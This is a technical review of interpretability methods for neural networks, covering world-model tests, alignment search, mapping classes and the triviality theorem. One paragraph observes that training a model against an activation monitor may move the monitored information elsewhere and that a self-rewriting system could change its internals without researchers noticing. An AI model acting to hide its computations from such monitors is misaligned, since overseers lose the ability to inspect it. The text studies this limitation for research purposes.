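*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the random bit comes next, so the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the one after it is certainly 0. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell which of the two symbols was the random one. The next symbol is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. An abstraction that has to predict only the next symbol can therefore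 treat the two histories as the same, but one that also has to predict the symbol after it cannot.

Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states as the limit of grouping histories by their predictions for the next symbol, then for the next two, and so on. They prove that no other grouping predicts better, and that causal states are the simplest grouping that predicts this well. They also prove that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. The grouping into "balanced" and "not balanced" lacks this property, so one can't update it symbol by symbol.

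Causal states describe the source of the data, and so what an ideal predictor would track. A network may fall short of that ideal, so despite their name, causal states are not evidence about causes inside it. Shalizi and Crutchfield use causality only in "an extremely weak sense", close to one event regularly following another. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses states of this kind to predict what trained networks should represent, but notes that the analysis does not predict how the networks generalise to sequences held out of training.

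No experiment can test every possible continuation, so one option is to weaken the definition explicitly. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) proves a version of the theorem in which two histories count as equivalent if no agent from a limited class could tell them apart within a fixed time. An interpretability claim could state its limits in the same way, for example "equivalent under all continuations of up to ten tokens".

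### Why the next token tests only part of a hidden state's role

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a hidden state affects the output in two ways. Later layers at the same token position use it to predict the next token, and later positions can access it through attention. If a researcher swaps a hidden state and scores only the next token, the test covers the first effect but misses any information that later positions would have drawn from that state.

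After "(" and "((", a language model trained on balanced strings of brackets should predict the same legal next tokens, since either bracket may follow. Swapping the two hidden states can leave this list unchanged even if a token three places later depends on the count. Running the model over several different continuations before scoring the swap can reveal that dependence.

Attention also makes a failed swap harder to interpret. Later positions can attend to the original brackets as well as the swapped hidden state, so the network may recompute the count. If the later answers do not change, the network may still have a count somewhere else. In a transformer, the counterpart of a Myhill–Nerode class is therefore everything that later positions can attend to, across positions and layers.

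Shai and colleagues found evidence that transformers retain more than the next prediction requires. They trained one on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. An ideal observer can have 36 different states of belief about where it is in the process, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. A linear map from the network's activations recovered these beliefs. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The map worked only with activations from all layers combined, presumably because distinctions that make no difference to the next token can disappear by the final layer.

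This result comes from regression, so it shows that the distinctions are present but not which later computations use them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter test on processes whose true states the experimenter knows. A proposed set of states must reproduce the transitions between states on held-out data, and interventions on a state must have effects specific to that state.

### Testing a network on continuations

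Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned Myhill–Nerode equivalence into a test for sequence models. Researchers then often checked only whether a model's top prediction was legal, such as a permitted move in a board game. The paper used a variant of Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, to show that this check can establish little. If the columns are 1,000 spaces high, a model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

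Vafa and colleagues prove that perfect next-token prediction after every possible prefix would be enough, because a continuation is just a series of next tokens. But a model that scores 99% can still have its errors concentrated on the tokens that distinguish two states. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at the shortest continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from another, which they call the Myhill–Nerode boundary. For brackets, "))" is on the boundary between two open brackets and one, because it is legal from the first state but not the second.

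Compression requires a model to accept the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state. Distinction requires it to separate prefixes that lead to different states. A continuation separates two states if it is valid from one but not the other. Distinction recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model treats as separating, and distinction precision is the share of continuations the model treats as separating that truly are. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

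Their main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained transformers on three kinds of route.

| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
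| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The columns after the first two show that the networks usually predicted different possible next moves depending on which route they had taken to the same corner. The first two columns alone might suggest that all three networks had learned the map. Even the network trained on random walks, which separated different states almost perfectly, failed to treat equal states alike half the time.

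The compression score is strict because two prefixes that lead to the same state have no true boundary, so any difference the model draws between them is an error, and the pair scores either 0 or 1. A pair can score 0 because a single token has probability 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other. But the networks' behaviour suggests that the faults were real. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-paths network fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of turns. However, the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions. As a control, they corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map reconstructed from those was much closer to the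 real one.

The test also separated two networks trained on the board game Othello that had scored about equally on the older checks. The network trained on randomly generated games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and began to fail as soon as detours were introduced.

These tests examine only a network's outputs. Failing one counts against the claim that the network tracks the relevant states, but even after a network passes, locating a variable inside it requires interventions.

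### Testing a network by training it further

A network can treat two inputs as equivalent now but treat them differently after further training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called the inductive bias probe. Suppose a network has learned to predict moves in a game. The experimenter picks a set of states, randomly assigns each state a label of 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on a small number of labelled examples. Inputs in the same state share a label, but the labels otherwise have no pattern. If the network organises what it learns by state, it should extend each label to other inputs in that state.

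After many repetitions with new labels, Vafa and colleagues measure how often the network gives the same label to inputs in the same state and how often it gives different labels to inputs in different states. They report both measures on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

When predicting the moves of an agent among five positions on a line, the transformer's top prediction was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, which is a recurrent model, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same architecture untrained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not made the transformer rely more on the board state in new tasks.

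The networks were more likely to merge two different states if the same next moves were legal in both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. So the bracket problem also occurs in trained networks, which can merge states that allow the same next steps but different later ones.

In their best-known experiment, a transformer learned to predict planetary orbits from 10 million simulated sequences, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law of gravity. A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

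The probe's score depends on both the network and the fine-tuning procedure. A low score shows that new learning did not build on the states, but the network may still contain traces of them. Other probes recover the board well from similar Othello networks.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to design choices. The original network represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received. When it received only the last two, linear probes recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When it received 100, they recovered the force less well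 (about 0.9) but the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). The networks that received more past positions also made more accurate predictions.

Two accurate networks can support different high-level models, one based on forces and one on fitted curves. If something nudged the planet halfway through its orbit, a network that fits one ellipse to its whole history should mispredict its path, while one that works from the last two positions should recover. Liu and colleagues similarly speculate that only the force-based network would generalise far beyond its training. But their evidence for which variables each network uses comes from probes, and the force and the ellipse are closely related under a constant gravitational pull, so an intervention would be a better test.

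Park and Choi study what happens when new data should change only some of a network's answers. They define equivalence relative to the network's current weights, a range of contexts and the computation of interest, so a change to any of these can change the grouping. Suppose two inputs both activate a shared component, which adds a value φ to the hidden state in proportion to how strongly the input activates it. If their activations differ by at most ε₁ before training and ε₂ after it, then the changes in what the component contributes to the two inputs differ by at most

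ε₂‖φ₂‖ + ε₁‖φ₁‖,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the component's values before and after. If the two inputs keep activating the component almost equally, training can hardly change its contribution to one without changing it for the other. The network has to separate them in some other way.

Park and Choi first taught language models a broad rule in modular arithmetic, withholding one subgroup of cases. They then gave the models answers for that subgroup that contradicted the rule, while repeating the earlier examples. The models often extended the original rule to the subgroup, and then failed to confine the correction to it, changing answers that should have stayed the same. This happened with full fine-tuning, with training only a small number of added weights, and with examples given only in the prompt. The result fits the account of shared components, but Park and Choi note that identifying those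 components would require causal analysis of the network's internals.

### Implementation and explanation

A high-level model may match every intervention on a network and still fail to predict the network's unseen future operations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* handles such cases by distinguishing whether a network implements a model from whether the model explains the network well.

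If a high-level model is an abstraction of a network under translation, every what-if question the model can express has a matching operation on the network that produces the predicted result. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more anyone could demand of an explanation of one fixed input-output behaviour of one network at one moment. They are therefore inclined to accept such an abstraction as enough for implementation in a minimal sense, even with no limit on the translation.

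But researchers are almost never in that position, and the paper gives three reasons. They observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know about the rest. They may want to predict what the system will do after further learning. The tasks they care about are also open-ended and often vaguely defined, so no list of inputs captures them.

The paper illustrates the difference with a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality on shapes and faces. Suppose we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success on shapes and arrows, because the child only has to apply the comparison used for faces to arrows. If the child fails, the intermediate state represented sameness of faces at most, and the explanation was too general.

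The same algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the circuit M*, but M* gives no reason to expect this kind of transfer. It has no component that compares the second pair, so the arrows have nothing to connect to. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that prediction depends on whether the algorithm uses parts native to how the system works. When it does, they see reason for optimism, because researchers tend to propose compact, general algorithms and there is evidence that learning systems also tend towards compact solutions.

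Some philosophers would apply the stricter requirement from the start and speak of representations only where they play a pivotal role in generalisation. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is sensible when the goal is to predict unseen cases. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also matters in practice because a claim that a network "implements" an algorithm may be based on control over one narrow behaviour, while readers take it as a prediction about unseen cases.

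Any forecast from internal structure is also open to the objection that the structure may not last. If a developer connects a language model to software that stores notes between steps, a plan that used to stay in the hidden states may be stored in a text file for some of the steps, where a mapping fitted to the hidden states would miss it. New architectures can make existing mappings meaningless, and training a model against a monitor that reads its activations may move the information somewhere else. A system that rewrites parts of itself could make all of these changes without a researcher noticing.

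This objection does not apply to claims about a frozen network with fixed surroundings. When the surroundings change, the researcher has to add the notes file to the low-level model and test the abstraction again. The objection is strongest when the network is trained further. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge in a footnote that explaining a system over time generally requires accounting for how it learns. Formally, training the network and then translating it would have to give the same result as translating it first and then updating the high-level model. The existing theory does not provide this directly, because its interventions override one another, whereas training updates accumulate. Until someone states and tests a high-level rule for learning, a claim about a network's algorithm is best read as applying to one version of the network.

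### What a description in words should predict

Interpretability researchers increasingly describe activations in sentences instead of mapping them to variables, and these descriptions need a causal target as much as variables do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with three targets: which inputs activate a given direction in a hidden state, whether and how the output changes when a hidden state from a different input replaces the original, and whether and how the output changes when part of the input is missing.

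Most of Li and colleagues' detailed scores concern which inputs activate a direction. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe directions in the hidden states of the original model. On directions held out from training, a judge model gave its descriptions 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions, compared with 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar known direction. They also measured how well a second model could predict a direction's activity from the description alone. The correlation was 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 for the reference descriptions. Similarity to an accepted description is therefore a poor measure of how well a description predicts activity, and even the best descriptions left most of the variation unexplained.

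A description could predict a unit's activity perfectly and still mislead readers about the network's algorithm. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built in 2021, one unit always holds i + j but has no effect on the output. "The sum of the first two numbers" predicts that unit's activity exactly, but anyone who took it as part of the algorithm would wrongly expect swapping the unit's value to change the answer. Li and colleagues address this gap by asking about replaced hidden states, but they trained a separate explainer for each type of question, so no single description had to cover all of them.

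A stricter test would give a single description to a human or machine reader who cannot see the activation. The reader would have to predict what happens when the activation is copied into other contexts and the network continues reading, including cases where nothing should change. In the bracket checker, "the string is not balanced" is true of the hidden states after both "(" and "((", so the reader cannot tell from it whether another ")" will balance the string. From "two brackets are open", the reader can predict that it will not.

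## How much freedom the mapping from network to algorithm is allowed

To test a claim about a network's algorithm, researchers must specify where the network encodes each of the algorithm's variables. They can do this by hand in a very small network, but in larger ones they usually let an optimiser search for the mapping, called an alignment map. If the class of permitted maps is large enough, the optimiser can find one that makes a false claim pass the test.

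### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains an alignment map while the network's own weights stay fixed. It works as follows.

1. Choose an algorithm, the variables to test, and a layer of the network. Decide how many coordinates each variable will occupy after the map. (A later version, Boundless DAS, learns this number too.)
2. Draw a base input and a source input for each variable under test. Run the algorithm on the base with those variables set to their source values, and record the answer.
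3. Perform the matching distributed interchange intervention on the network, swapping each variable's coordinates under the current map.
4. Adjust the map by gradient descent so that the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability.
5. After many rounds, measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs.

The loss that the optimiser minimises is

loss(φ) = − Σₙ log p_φ(yₙ | baseₙ, sourcesₙ).

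Here φ is the alignment map, yₙ is the algorithm's answer in trial n, and p_φ is the probability that the network gives this answer after the swap.

In the "p and q" network, a rotation has one parameter, its angle. Suppose the network's probability of "true" is 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 1.8))), where s is the sum of its two hidden units. Copying p from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should give "true". Without rotation, the sum is 1.54, which adds 2.7 to the loss. At 10 degrees the sum is 1.74 and adds 1.0, and at 20 degrees it is 1.88 and adds 0.4. Training on this pair alone would move the angle beyond 20 degrees. But at 30 degrees, copying p from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives a sum of 1.71, below the 1.8 needed for "true", so that swap fails. Over all sixteen pairs, the loss is lowest at about 16 degrees, where every swap of p succeeds. An optimiser can therefore reach 100% IIA without finding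 the rotation that recovers p exactly.

Sutter and colleagues point out that DAS takes a low loss as sufficient evidence for the abstraction. The loss depends only on the network's final output, not on whether the swapped coordinates hold the variable's value or whether the network relies on them when nobody intervenes. The restriction on the map therefore has to exclude maps that produce the right outputs in some other way.

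### The map classes and what they assume

Each map class corresponds to a hypothesis about how networks store information.

| Map class | What a variable can correspond to | Hypothesis about storage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A group of individual units | Privileged bases: single units carry meaning |
| Rotation | Perpendicular directions in the hidden state | Linear representation: information lies along directions |
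| Invertible linear | Directions at any angle to each other | Linear representation |
| Reversible network | Curved coordinates, as complex as the map's size allows | Non-linear representation: information may take any form |

The identity map has nothing to train, so the search is over groups of units. Sutter and colleagues build each variable's group one unit at a time, adding the unit that lowers the loss most. If the claim passes the test, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network in the ordinary sense.

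Rotations, the original choice for DAS, preserve lengths and angles. A rotation that gives a variable one coordinate reads and writes the variable's value along the same direction. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the hidden state, so it can read along one direction and write along another. This makes it easier to combine information from one direction with an effect on the output from another. In their 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues use "linear" only for orthogonal matrices, which are rotations, possibly combined with a reflection.

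A reversible network can bend the hidden state but remains exactly invertible. It splits the hidden state into halves u and v, and each of its layers computes

u′ = u + F(v), then v′ = v + G(u′),

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, one computes v = v′ − G(u′) and then u = u′ − F(v). F and G need not be invertible themselves, so researchers can make the map more powerful by enlarging them or stacking more layers.

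### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task if the alignment map can be any invertible function. The abstraction holds for all interchange interventions, including those whose source run contains an intervention.

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
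- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output, with no tie for the most probable one.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network correctly adds three digits a, b and c, and has a layer of two hidden units that takes a different state for each of the 1,000 inputs. The false claim is that the network first adds b and c and then adds a. We number the inputs from 0 to 999 and choose a map that turns each hidden state into two copies of its input's number. The hidden state for (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and the one for (7, 0, 2) becomes (702, 702). We assign the first coordinate to the variable b + c and leave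 the second unassigned.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (7, 0, 2) as the source, the swap produces (702, 123). No input has this code, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. The algorithm takes b + c = 2 from the source and a = 1 from the base, so it returns 3. We define the inverse map to send (702, 123) to a hidden state from which the network also outputs 3. After we do the same for all 999,000 mismatched codes, every swap agrees with the false claim. If a network stored a + b separately from c, swapping a + b would give 7 + 0 + 3 = 10, but tests with this map never require that swap.

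The map must stay invertible, so no two codes can share a hidden state. There are always enough hidden states because a small enough change to one leaves the most probable output the same. Uncountably many hidden states therefore lead to each output, while the inputs and swaps require only countably many. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry everything the later layers need.

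In the example, the map carries out the entire false algorithm. It identifies the two inputs, looks up the answer and selects a hidden state that makes the network output that answer. The network only has to have different hidden states for different inputs and be able to produce each answer.

The assumptions are mild but do not always hold. Layers with ReLU units can give two different inputs the same hidden state, though Sutter and colleagues found no such collisions in the small networks they tested. They also prove that, ignoring rounding error, transformers with random weights give every input a different hidden state with probability 1. In some language models, certain tokens can never be the most probable output, but this seems to be rare in practice.

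### What optimisers could find

The theorem implies that a map exists, but a map with a separate entry for almost every pair of inputs might be impossible to learn from a sample. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different classes. They started with three-layer networks with 16 hidden units that solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy.

Identity maps generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities and for the one that computes only the left equality was much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers, which might suggest that the network no longer keeps the equalities separate by that point. With reversible networks, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A claim about where the network stores a variable therefore depends on the map class as well as on the network. When the network being studied had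 random weights, reversible-network maps also reached over 80% IIA for the both-equalities algorithm, where guessing would give about 50%.

For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every class of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their reversible networks were too small, since further experiments indicated that the hidden states contain the first object's identity. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard instead emphasise that even reversible networks with several layers failed to learn the maps behind the theorem, which they expect to be gerrymandered and very complex.

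The two readings are compatible. For the equality algorithms, the map has to move a true-or-false value that the trained network may already compute. For the first-object algorithm, the map has to compare the source's first object with the base's second object, which the network did not do in either run, so the map probably has to do more of the computation. But the failure of a map of one size is weak evidence against a claim, because a larger map might succeed. The experiments on language models also show that the difficulty was far from general.

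These experiments used indirect object identification, where a sentence introduces two people and one then gives or says something to the other. After "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", the answer is "Ana". The algorithm being tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm returns the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The example is ABBA, so if we swap in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence, the answer should change to "Ben".

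Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. But with reversible networks as maps, the algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly before any training, when their weights were random. The smallest models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' hidden states become confined to a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

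A model that cannot do the task can score near 100%, because the map can supply nearly every answer when almost all test pairs use different inputs as base and source. When an input serves as its own source, the swap changes nothing, so the model has to get the answer right by itself. This is why the theorem assumes a network that solves the task.

In the 410-million-parameter model, more powerful maps reached high IIA earlier in training. The model began to master the task at around step 3,000, but a reversible network with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training progressed. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

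### Triviality arguments about computation

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a computation. One early answer was that the object's states must map to the computation's states in the same order. But a rock warming in the sun also passes through a sequence of distinct states. If any mapping is allowed, those states can be matched to the steps of any program, and the rock would count as running it. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) made well-known triviality arguments of this kind.

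David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation needs more structure. The computation's state must have several components, each corresponding to a part of the object. The causal relations among those parts must match the computation's rules, which cover what would happen in other states as well as what does happen. The rock's sequence of states doesn't show what the rock would do if the program received a different input.

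Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds under demands of this sort. The map assigns each variable its own coordinate, and every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. However, both coordinates in the adding example contain the whole input, and only the map separates them. Chalmers' requirement would exclude the example if the parts had to exist in the network before anyone applies a map. That would mean allowing only the identity map, or at least only a narrow class of maps, and the requirement does not specify which.

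### Accepting triviality and asking more of explanations

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept an unrestricted map for implementation in a minimal sense, but they consider narrowing it by appealing either to a notion of natural parts or to a separate theory of what internal states represent. They argue that because an unrestricted map already gives perfect control, either appeal would need support from outside the view that causal explanation is about control and what-if questions.

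They even suggest a positive reading of the proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms that people understand. They compare the theorem to results showing that an agent with certain behavior must have some corresponding internal structure. But to follow the recipe in the adding example, one must already know the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs. The recipe does control the network, but it relies on the table of answers in the map, so it gives no new information about how the network adds.

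Definitions of representation exclude some of these cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard count an internal state as representing a property when the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The last condition is a problem for very flexible maps. If a network sometimes treats two different faces as the same, we can call this a mistake only if we explain the network by an algorithm that compares faces correctly. An algorithm that fits the network more closely would have a variable that copies the network's errors, and then nothing would count as an error. So to claim that a network represents a property, we sometimes have to prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits better, and IIA alone gives no reason to do so.

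Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should help predict behaviour in new cases, and there is some evidence that simple maps do so. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables using only linear maps and found that this helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in a different currency. Such a result gives researchers a reason to use linear maps without assuming in advance that networks store information linearly.

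This reply avoids the problem the theorem raises, but it makes claims about implementation less informative. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, then saying that a network implements a particular algorithm tells us only that it solves the task. People who use interpretability results usually want to know more, so the claim has to be accompanied by the class of maps allowed or a record of successful predictions.

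### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow complex maps but discount what they achieve. Probing research faced the same choice between forbidding and discounting, because a powerful enough probe can learn the answers itself. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels and compared that with its score on the real property. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, counted the bits needed to describe the probe together with its errors, or trained probes without labels. Sutter and colleagues note that none of these proposals settled the debate, and that nobody has found a principled way to balance accuracy against complexity for alignment maps.

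A complexity penalty also depends on how complexity is measured. The number of layers in a reversible network is a convenient measure, but a function that needs many layers in one kind of network may need few in another. Even so, the results on the largest Pythia model support reporting scores for several map classes side by side. The eight-layer map's score alone could not distinguish the trained model from a random one, but the full set of scores could, because simpler maps succeeded only on the trained model. This comparison requires no fixed trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but it does require training the same maps on a network that has not learned the task.

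Testing on new inputs is another way to penalise complexity, since a map that works like a lookup table has no entries for inputs it has not seen. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested them on another, and IIA was low. But when the training and test sets shared names, their maps did generalise to new sentences, even reaching near-perfect scores on random models. Holding out random examples is therefore too weak a test, at least for this task.

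### Restricting maps to linear functions

Researchers most often choose the linear restriction. It blocks the theorem's construction, because a linear map can't assign hidden states to swapped codes one at a time. It should also suit neural networks, because a layer typically begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix and can therefore easily use information that lies along a direction. Work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax has found variables with linear maps. In the hierarchical-equality network that Geiger and colleagues studied, no grouping of individual units worked, but a rotation did.

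The objection to allowing only linear maps is that this assumes part of what researchers want to find out. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it and suggest that it is absent. Sutter and colleagues say that the Pythia results incline them to favour linear storage, because scores for linear maps followed the model's real ability, but they could not turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task.

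Small recurrent networks provide the clearest evidence of non-linear storage. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called onion representations. Each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence determines the vector's order of magnitude. If a symbol appears twice, the network stores both occurrences along the same line, at very different scales. No rotation can give the two positions separate coordinates, so swapping the value along that line replaces both at once. A non-linear map could separate them by scale.

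The evidence for non-linear storage is weaker in language models. These models place the days of the week on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they place numbers on a helix. A circle needs two dimensions, but a rotation can isolate the plane it lies in, and a researcher can swap both coordinates together. These shapes are therefore compatible with linear storage unless each variable must occupy a single direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though they add that more complex shapes will probably need attention too. Examples are lacking partly because most searches have used linear maps.

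Restricting maps to linear functions also does not exclude every false claim. *Parasite Features* shows that even rotations can fit spurious features.

### Individual neurons as natural units

In late 2026 several researchers argued for the stricter choice of treating individual neurons as the units of explanation. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit inside an MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state that passes from layer to layer. If a network's variables correspond to groups of neurons, researchers can test algorithms with the identity map instead of training a map.

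*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits directly. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to re-express activations as many features, only a few of them active at a time. Many researchers had abandoned neurons for these features because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

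In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for neurons that mix unrelated concepts. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job.

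The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests parts of this claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

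A neuron can respond to many inputs and still contribute one thing to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" in unrelated contexts, such as text about the Gospel writer and text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine many units.

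The sparsity figures look less striking across a wider range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation in terms of neurons may therefore involve more parts as models grow, even if each part is easier to understand. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share they kept rises from 7.8% to about 18% if one counts the shared expert, which processes every token and which they left intact.

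These findings make the identity map more plausible for activations inside MLP blocks. They are weaker evidence about the hidden states that pass between layers, which DAS usually analyses. Each neuron adds a vector to the hidden state, and that vector can point in any direction, so the hidden state's coordinates need not correspond to anything. A researcher who accepts the identity map for neurons could still need a rotation to analyse the hidden state.

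A neuron with one describable role is also not the same as a variable in an algorithm. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. To test whether groups of neurons can serve as variables, a researcher could assign an algorithm's variables to separate groups of MLP neurons, swap their activations between inputs, and compare the resulting IIA with that of a learned rotation on the same layer.

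## Spurious pathways that pass the test with simple mappings

A linear map cannot act as a lookup table, but it can combine two directions that the network does not connect. The combined coordinate gets its value from one direction and changes the output through the other. This is how the mapping in the thought experiment made a subject's gender control the verb.

### A swap that switches on a silent unit

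Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a very small network to show how this happens. Its input is a single number x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2·h2 + h3.

The network therefore outputs x, and only h3 carries the input to the output. The unit h1 also equals x, but Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected because it has no connection to the output. They call h2 dormant because it has a strong connection to the output but is 0 on every input.

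To swap a single direction v between two inputs, where v has length 1, one computes

new state = base + (v·source − v·base) v.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If v points along h3, the swap gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be if h3 holds x. If v is instead (1, 1, 0)/√2, it mixes h1 with h2 and leaves out h3. The swap then adds 2 to both h1 and h2, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. For any base x and source x′, the new state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′, so the claim that this direction holds x gets 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Yet h3 keeps its old value, and the whole change in the output comes through h2, which is 0 on every ordinary input.

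The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 sends half of the difference between the inputs into h1, where it has no effect, and half into h2. The weight of 2 on h2 doubles the second half, which makes up for losing the first. If the weight were 1, the output would move only halfway, from 1 to 3. An invertible linear map that is not a rotation would work without the doubling, because it can read the difference from h1 and write all of it to h2.

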